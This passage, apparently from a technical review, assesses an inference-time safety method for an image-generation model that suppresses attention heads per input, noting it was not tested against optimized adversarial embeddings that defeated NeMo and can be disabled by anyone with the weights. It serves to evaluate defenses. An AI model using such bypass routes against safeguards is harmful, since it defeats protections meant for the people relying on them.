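They do not report a test with optimized embeddings, the test that NeMo failed. Their method might do better because it chooses which heads to suppress for each input instead of fixing them in advance. If an embedding reached the image through different heads, the method might suppress those instead. Running the 50-step search with the suppression switched on would test this. But the method works only during image generation and doesn't change the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can turn it off.
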